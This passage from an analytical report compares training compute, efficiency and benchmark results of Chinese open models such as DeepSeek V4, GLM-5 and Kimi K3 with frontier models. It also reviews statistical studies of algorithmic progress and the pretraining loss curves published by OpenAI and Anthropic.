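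These methods save less in pretraining than the figures for long texts imply. DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of only 4,000 tokens and introduced sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens. The savings matter more in reinforcement learning and in use, when models write long chains of reasoning or work through large amounts of code.

### DeepSeek V4: three times the compute

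For the 2026 models, outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute from model size and the number of training tokens. The table includes Kimi K2 (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, *Kimi K2*, 2025) as the baseline for K3.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
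| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed | Unknown |

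V4-Pro used about three times as much pretraining compute as V3 did 16 months earlier. Frontier compute would have grown more than eightfold over the same period on Epoch AI's trend of fivefold a year, so DeepSeek's compute gap with the frontier widened almost threefold. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that should have lengthened DeepSeek's lag by about five months.

DeepSeek's results show a smaller change, if any. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that V3 performed on par with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then six or seven months old. It estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by three to six months in reasoning, while CAISI estimated an overall lag of eight months. DeepSeek may have made up the difference with better data and methods, more reinforcement learning, or the outputs of other developers' models. The training reports don't show how much, if at all,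 each of these contributed.

The two V4 models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same developer trained both with nearly the same methods and amount of text. V4-Pro took 3.9 times as much compute. These are their scores before later training:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Factual recall (FACTS Parametric) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
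| Academic exam (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| Long documents (LongBench-V2) | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 86.9 | 87.5 |

V4-Flash trails V4-Pro most in factual recall, probably because V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters in which to store facts. After later training, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek let it generate longer reasoning, but it still trailed on the hardest agent tasks. A developer short of training compute can therefore make up for some of the lost capability by using more compute at inference, though this doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

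V4-Flash also shows DeepSeek's progress. It took about a quarter less compute to pretrain than the original V3 and uses about a third as many parameters per token, yet it beat V3.2 on most tests. It did worse on some, including MATH and a test of practical coding.

V4 was harder to train than V3, which had needed no rollbacks to an earlier state of the model. V4's loss jumped repeatedly, and rollbacks didn't stop the jumps from recurring. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It capped those values and, whenever the loss jumped, temporarily had the router use slightly older parameters. The second remedy slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was active. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

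### GLM-5 and Kimi K3

GLM-5 took about twice as much pretraining compute as V3. On average across eight benchmarks that Z.ai chose, it performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were then two to three months old. This comparison probably understates GLM-5's lag, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks understated V4's.

Z.ai also ran into trouble during training. In reinforcement learning, fast versions of the operation that selects tokens for sparse attention didn't always select the same tokens from the same input, and the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. A slower, consistent version solved the problem but gave up some of the speed gained from sparse attention.

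Customers have since tested the successors to these models in ordinary work. Ameya Kanitkar of the measurement company Larridin told Osmonbekov that models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.6 handle about 75 per cent of its clients' engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and acknowledged in its launch post that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 ranked fourth in the world on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index.

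Moonshot has said much less about its hardware. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, says the company did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of tokens or the chip-hours for Kimi K3. The article guesses that Moonshot has several thousand H100-generation chips but no large Blackwell systems. A reader's notes on the previous model, *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), say that K2 ran on H800s.

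The guess is at least possible. If K3 was trained on between 15.5 trillion tokens, like K2, and 33 trillion, like V4-Pro, its training would have taken about 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. 5,000 H800s running at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3 would need roughly two to four and a half months to do that much computation.

Moonshot says in its release statement (华尔街见闻, *Kimi K3开放日*) that it worked with limited compute and, by its own estimate, got 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute with K3 as with K2. The two releases were a year apart, so this is close to the threefold yearly gain assumed in the theoretical examples and far below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

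K3 is larger than K2, and one way it limits the added network traffic is by sending shorter vectors to its experts. It sends each token to 16 experts per layer instead of eight, but halves the length of each vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, so the total per layer stays at 57,344. Traffic per token still rises by about half because K3 has 93 layers instead of 61.

According to Kimi, an early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that each carry out one calculation on a chip. In a later 24-hour test, K3 cut the running time of its own main attention kernel by 74 per cent. If models can do this routinely, developers can use a capable model to get more output from their existing chips, although leaders can do the same with stronger models.

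K3 is less efficient in use than in training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median, and was the slowest model in the comparison. Running the tests with K3 cost 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. Efficient training had brought K3 near the frontier, but three days after its launch Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to a headline from Yicai, the news outlet that published 吕's article.

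### Training on Huawei chips and running on them

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, while a single machine may be enough to run it. Many Chinese announcements about Huawei chips concern only running models, which is easier than training them.

Z.ai, for example, adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese companies, including Huawei, but describes this work as deployment. To fit the model on one Huawei machine, Z.ai stored the experts as four-bit numbers and most other parts as eight-bit numbers. It also merged 13 small operations into one to reduce delays. Z.ai says the machine performs about as well as two unnamed foreign chips and halves the cost of processing long texts.

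For V4, DeepSeek tested its method of overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times when a model has to respond quickly, as in reinforcement learning. These tests don't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.

V4's design also makes Huawei's fast links less valuable. DeepSeek calculates that a chip can hide all of V4-Pro's expert traffic behind computation if it does no more than 6,144 FLOP for each byte its link can carry. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 1,000, and Nvidia's B300 does about 5,400 within its rack. Both are under the threshold, so Huawei gains nothing further from its extra bandwidth, and its slower arithmetic limits its speed.

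*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what developers disclose. It covers the documentation of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It found that, among notable developers, only Z.ai had documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips, though this doesn't show that Z.ai trained GLM-5 in particular on them. Press reports suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this in its documentation.

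The best-known reported failure is DeepSeek's R2 model. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025, in an article cited by Ríos and colleagues, that DeepSeek had failed several times to train R2 on Huawei chips, then went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Huawei chips for inference. If the report is right, something besides slow arithmetic also held DeepSeek back.

### How much the reports leave out

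Ríos and colleagues found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 per cent of the 3,876 models. Nvidia chips appeared in the records of 1,581. The search may have overcounted, because it included terms such as CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which can appear in a model's files simply because the model runs on Nvidia chips. Closed models are no better documented, and Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of the notable ones.

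V3's report is therefore an exception. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists chips, hours and cost for V3 but leaves all three columns blank for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3. Fuller disclosure is possible, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows for an unrelated family of open models, with the release of logs from 58 training runs along with 380 intermediate versions and the training data.

Developers have little reason to publish runs that fail. If a company needs three attempts of equal size to produce one good model, it has used three times the compute in the published estimate. The reports also don't show how many developers with similar chips tried the same methods and failed. Because an excellent team trained V3 on its 2,048 H800s, the result doesn't show what a typical team would do with the same chips.

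The reports also leave out the total cost of research. DeepSeek excludes it from the $5.6 million figure, and the other reports describe many comparisons between methods without adding up the compute used. A follower with few chips may depend on earlier research that was done with many more. Research compute matters less for a developer that copies a published method, as Z.ai did with sparse attention.

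Help from stronger models is the hardest input to count. For GLM-5's reinforcement learning, Z.ai picked mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models" such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. Z.ai thus used the American models to identify which hard problems were solvable, but the estimate for GLM-5 doesn't include the compute used to train them.

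A model can learn from its developer's own models as well as from those of other developers. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. DeepSeek paid for that compute itself, but the formula based on pretraining tokens leaves it out. To work out how much capability a developer produced with its own chips, an outsider would need to know which models served as teachers, what they contributed and who paid to train them.

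## Statistical studies of many models: compute, shared progress and developer skill

Each training report covers a single run that the developer chose to describe. Statistical studies compare hundreds of models to separate the effect of training compute from that of better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

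### What ten times the compute adds

They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β0 + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50 per cent and about 2.2 at 90 per cent. δ is the same for all models released in one period, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. ν is the same for all models from one developer and represents its "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

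The estimated β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For the larger half of the models from ten major developers, β is 0.47. The table shows how each value affects a model's score.

| Score before | With ten times the compute (β = 0.79) | With ten times the compute (β = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 69% | 61% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

This supports the fixed-points reading, in which every tenfold gap in compute corresponds to the same number of points, as long as the points are log-odds and not percentages. The lower value for large models may mean that extra compute improves them less. It may also come from random errors in the compute figures, which flatten the slope, since the figures for large closed models are the least reliable.

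The other terms can also be converted to compute, since an effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/β). The last period's δ is 0.69 higher than the first's, which is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so shared methods improved roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold gain assumed in the theoretical examples. But the middle period's δ was already 0.70, so on this exam the field as a whole made no measurable progress in methods between early and late 2024.

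The capability developers get from a given amount of compute varies more between developers than between periods. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are between 9 and 13 times, but the errors are so large that the true factor could be 1. The study therefore can't show whether the leading American developers have better methods than anyone else.

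DeepSeek's poor rating conflicts with its training reports, and a mistake in the data probably explains part of it. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which comes from counting all of its parameters instead of only those it uses for each token. The correct figure is about 18 times lower.

Microsoft's high rating may be partly due to other models. Epoch AI cites the company's Phi series as a good example of training on synthetic text, and the data doesn't include the compute behind the models that generated such text.

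Models from the same developer also differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into score. A model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Specialisation accounts for some of this, since a model tuned for mathematics may do badly on a general exam however well its developer trained it. The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of models suggests, because about 770 of them are versions of 211 base models, and each version has the compute figure of its base model.

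### A third of the variation, but most of the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Developer effects explain between 14 and 34 per cent, depending on which models the sample includes, and shared progress between 3 and 10 per cent. To get these shares, Mertens and colleagues averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which it could enter the equation. The split hardly changed when they used shorter periods or a different S-shaped curve.

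For the best models, they attribute far more to compute. It accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the top model in their last.

The 32 per cent describes differences among all the models, many of which had similar amounts of compute, whereas the frontier figures cover everything that separates one top model from the bottom of the scale, usually including an enormous amount of compute. The frontier figures also depend on where the scale starts. The published coefficients reproduce 77 and 88 per cent if it starts at about 10^18 FLOP, but would give 62 and 84 per cent if it started at 10^21.

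The change from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

On these numbers, compute explains more than the whole improvement. But the calculation relies on the frontier's compute having grown 5,000-fold in 19 months, which is hard to believe. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate for the much later GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has since said that public estimates for its own models have typically been too high. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were also far too high, we would expect a large negative effect for the individual model, which is what the study found.

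The starting point introduces an error in the other direction. GPT-4 had come out four months before Llama 2 with about 26 times as much compute, so Llama 2 was not at the frontier in 2023. If frontier compute had followed Epoch AI's trend of growing fivefold a year, it would have grown about 13-fold in 19 months. That growth would have added 0.9 to the log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

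Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that had outside estimates, and compute still made the largest contribution. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure is inflated. If V3's compute is calculated from only its active parameters, compute rose about fourfold from Llama 2 to V3 and would explain roughly 0.5 of a total gain of 1.8. A corrected regression would give somewhat different coefficients, but the claim that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance lacks reliable support.

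Even a correct figure of that kind would be of little use for comparing rivals. Two developers competing at the same time may differ in compute by a factor of 6 or 25, not 5,000. Efficiency varies more than tenfold among one developer's own models, so differences in skill can hide a tenfold compute gap or make it look twice as large.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single exam becomes useless for ranking models once the best ones get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore developed the method behind the ECI, which links many benchmarks together. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

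score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

In this formula C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests.

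The scores determine only differences, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0. They also set its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 fit, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

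A single number can't describe specialised models well. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues found that models scored about 3 ECI points higher on benchmarks that developers like to report than on others, though this difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to tune more aggressively. Since many followers release their weights, the index may understate how far behind they are.

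The index can put a number on the fixed-points reading. The researchers needed models that differ in compute but not in method, and found enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Within a family, capability should follow

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points, with a range from 7 to 11 across the families. A slope fitted to all models gives 12 points, but this is probably too high because models with more compute also tend to have better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a value equivalent to 15.

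At 9 points for each tenfold gap, a 25-fold gap is worth about 13 points. The frontier would take around 11 months to gain that much at its pace since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, it also found that 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ten times the compute would then multiply the time horizon by 3.6, not far from the 2.8 that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found. The two results are not independent, since both rely on Llama 3.1.

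### How fast methods improve

Once k is known, b can be calculated for every model with a compute estimate. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. With k = 0.168, this means the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.30/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress and growth in compute for the rest. Methods play a much larger role in this estimate than in that of Mertens and colleagues, and this estimate uses a more believable growth rate for compute.

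The figure of six is still very uncertain, as the other methods that Ho and colleagues tried make clear:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| k from model families (main method) | 6-fold (4-fold with Llama 2, 20-fold with Llama 3.1) |
| k from all models | 2.7-fold |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20-fold |
| Tracking the cheapest models at each capability level | 10-fold (from 2-fold to 400-fold) |

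Most of the disagreement comes from k. If compute seems to add little capability (a low k), more of the progress must come from better methods, so the estimated efficiency gain rises. With a low k, a follower's compute gap leaves it fewer points behind, and better methods help it catch up sooner.

Estimates can also be biased, less obviously, because developers don't choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examined a 2024 study which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year. That study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. But a developer may see in small experiments that its methods are good and then decide to train on more data. The regression would then attribute to the data some of the improvement that came from the methods,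 and so understate progress in methods. A developer with good methods may instead settle for less data because it is already ahead, in which case the regression would overstate that progress.

In a simulation with true progress of 45 per cent a year, Whitfill got estimates of 16.5 and 93 per cent, depending on the direction of the bias. Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study's estimate was too high. Its exponent for the effect of extra training text on loss was only 0.04, compared with about 0.37 in experiments with fixed methods. If selection explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be nine times too high, and an estimated threefold yearly gain would shrink to 13 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

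Using model families avoids part of the problem, because methods hardly vary within a family. But it still assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, and the ablation experiments contradict that assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the assumption must hold for the slope of capability against compute to also measure the value of better methods.

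### Catching up and advancing the frontier

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the prominent estimates. For a given score on Artificial Analysis's index, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fits a line through them. Across many scores, the compute needed falls by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

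Alibaba's Qwen models show that such speeds are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and costs more to run on the same tests. Some of the compute saved in training is therefore needed for inference, and a developer short of chips has to supply that too.

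One critic objected that a few inefficient large models account for the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 reached high scores with a lot of compute and, in the critic's view, mediocre methods, so almost any successor would look like a breakthrough. Leaving out both models lowered the higher estimate only to 44-fold and did not reduce the lower one, and the critic withdrew the objection.

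A broader version of the worry remains, because the estimates for single scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues give an example of how extreme estimates can arise. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, and extending that rate over a year would give a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

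Catching up means reaching a level that some model has already reached, so a high catch-up rate doesn't mean that the frontier advances equally fast. The contribution of methods to advancing the frontier is harder to measure, because it depends on what old methods would have achieved with today's compute, and nobody trains models with old methods and that much compute.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let a developer go beyond what the best models can already do. An early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, although the teacher had to be trained first.

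The same thing affects Mertens and colleagues' results for small models. They found that the compute major developers needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP is enough for about 100 billion tokens of that further training and leaves out the original model's training.

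Running existing AI capabilities more efficiently may not produce new ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Better efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the tasks they can already do, but the remaining tasks still limit research progress. Tadepalli compares this to replacing one outstanding researcher with many first-year students.

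For a follower's lag, though, the relevant rate is catch-up, because the follower is trying to match a model that already exists. If its compute grows fourfold a year and the compute needed to match that model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of five to seven months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the lag is 11 months. The efficiency estimates differ by a factor of 20, but the lag only about doubles because it depends on their logarithms.

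Most followers will probably take longer to catch up than these short lags suggest. The catch-up rate describes the most efficient model from any developer at each level, and an ordinary follower won't always be the one that trains it.

The disagreement is more serious for rules based on training compute, whose thresholds must fall as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites the full range, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A thousandfold fall would take more than six years at the lower rate and about 20 months at the higher one.

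### The best score a budget allows

A developer wants to know how good a model it could build with the compute it has, and averages across models are of limited use for that. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what is achievable from about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed after post-training (all training after the first stage). This score is less sensitive to a single freak result than the maximum.

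The attainable score follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute. With 10^24 FLOP, it is 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. Before post-training, the pattern is much less regular, and models with more compute often score lower than models with less. More compute seems to reliably raise the score a model can reach after post-training, even when its score before post-training is no higher.

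Some of this regularity is built in, because the fitted curve can't slope downward. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2 per cent, so it could have been as high as 4 per cent, twice what was intended. But models released up to March 2026 also mostly stayed below the old curves, except in mathematics.

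A stable curve means better methods did little to reduce the compute needed for a top score. This agrees with the lack of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro during 2024, although both studies use the same public leaderboard. The choice of tests probably explains much of the large difference between this result and a sixfold or 60-fold yearly gain, since Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where methods have improved fastest.

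How much a compute gap holds back a follower therefore depends on the kind of task. By the end of the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94 per cent on the hardest MATH problems but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which tests more knowledge. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model is also weak at factual recall. A small model may still have used a lot of training compute, because developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Even in mathematics, the newest models raised the attainable score mainly at the high end of compute, so recent methods may have helped the richest developers most.

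### Reinforcement learning and other missing compute

Most of these data come from before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute the models use while reasoning. When they added these models back, frontier progress appeared to depend less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

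The ECI includes reasoning models, and Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress has been roughly twice as fast since about April 2024. But Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how efficiently developers use it. It cites an estimate that early reasoning models gave a one-off efficiency gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A yearly rate measured over a period that includes that gain may be too high for later years.

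Uncounted compute also makes developers look more skilled than they are. Suppose a leader and a follower each use 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, and the leader uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A dataset that counts only pretraining would show equal compute, and a regression would attribute the leader's higher score to better methods. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, studies that count only pretraining will attribute more of the leader's chip advantage to skill.

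Old benchmarks cause an error in the same direction. Many contain faulty questions, so even a perfect model would score below 100 per cent. If the real maximum on an exam is 90 per cent, a model that improves from 80 to 88 per cent has eliminated four-fifths of its avoidable errors, but its log-odds rise by only 0.6. The regression then underestimates what the largest training runs gain from their extra compute.

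## Company disclosures: pretraining loss, training compute and spending

Statistical studies rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute because leading developers usually keep the real figures secret. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of pretraining losses for their models, and Anthropic also gave an upper limit for the training compute of most of its recent models.

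The disclosures were part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and not go below each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by disclosing Anthropic's pretraining losses and arguing against relying on loss alone.

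### Two loss curves

The table gives some of the published losses. The first two come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
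| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
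| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times.

Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, but by less. Its loss fell by 0.016 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year until November, 2.7 times as fast.

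Neither company published the training compute behind each point, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

They can't even work out the total gain in effective compute, because it depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test data. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, that would take about three times the effective compute if the irreducible loss were zero, 11 times if it were 0.45 and 60 times if it were 0.60. (The exponent comes from ordinary text and may be different for code.)

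In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly making up for its own two-year failure to scale up pretraining. In gw's account, OpenAI trained a model nicknamed Spud around March 2026 and could then quickly apply the compute it had built up over those two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

The published losses fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, one of the world's richest developers got very little pretraining progress from its extra chips for two years, which made it unusually easy for followers to catch up. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster in 2026, so OpenAI's own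 troubles are probably not the whole explanation.

### Why the levels are not comparable

Anthropic's and OpenAI's finished models are much closer in capability than in pretraining loss. Anthropic's lowest loss, taken at face value, is less than a third of OpenAI's, which would correspond to a perplexity of 1.25 compared with 2.08. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. Even that small difference may overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones.

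The losses differ so much partly because each company uses its own code as test data, and any model predicts repetitive code more easily than varied code. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Companies also split text into tokens differently, and each reports its loss per token. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.9 on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If another company's software splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.0.

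This may even distort comparisons between OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, and GPT-4o's tokens are longer, the chart understates the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test data.

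Developers could solve the token problem by testing their models on the same text and dividing the loss by the number of characters. But Kaplan points out that some training choices, such as how quickly a developer reduces the learning rate at the end of training, can raise the loss without making the finished model less capable. A difference in loss between two developers' models could therefore be partly due to these choices.

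### Equal loss, unequal capability

Even within one company, models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in capability. The table compares some published losses with AECI scores and Epoch AI's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
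| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.) GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's scale. On Epoch AI's scale, the gap is just under 10 points, and the two models' uncertainty ranges don't overlap. A limit based on loss alone, set between the two models' losses, would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 while allowing it to train o3, the more capable model.

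The main reason is the reinforcement learning stage. A developer gives the model many problems, checks its answers, and adjusts its parameters to make whatever led to good answers more likely. This can teach the model to work through a problem in steps, check its work and try again after a mistake. None of this affects pretraining loss, which developers measure beforehand. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and later training as letting it access that knowledge.

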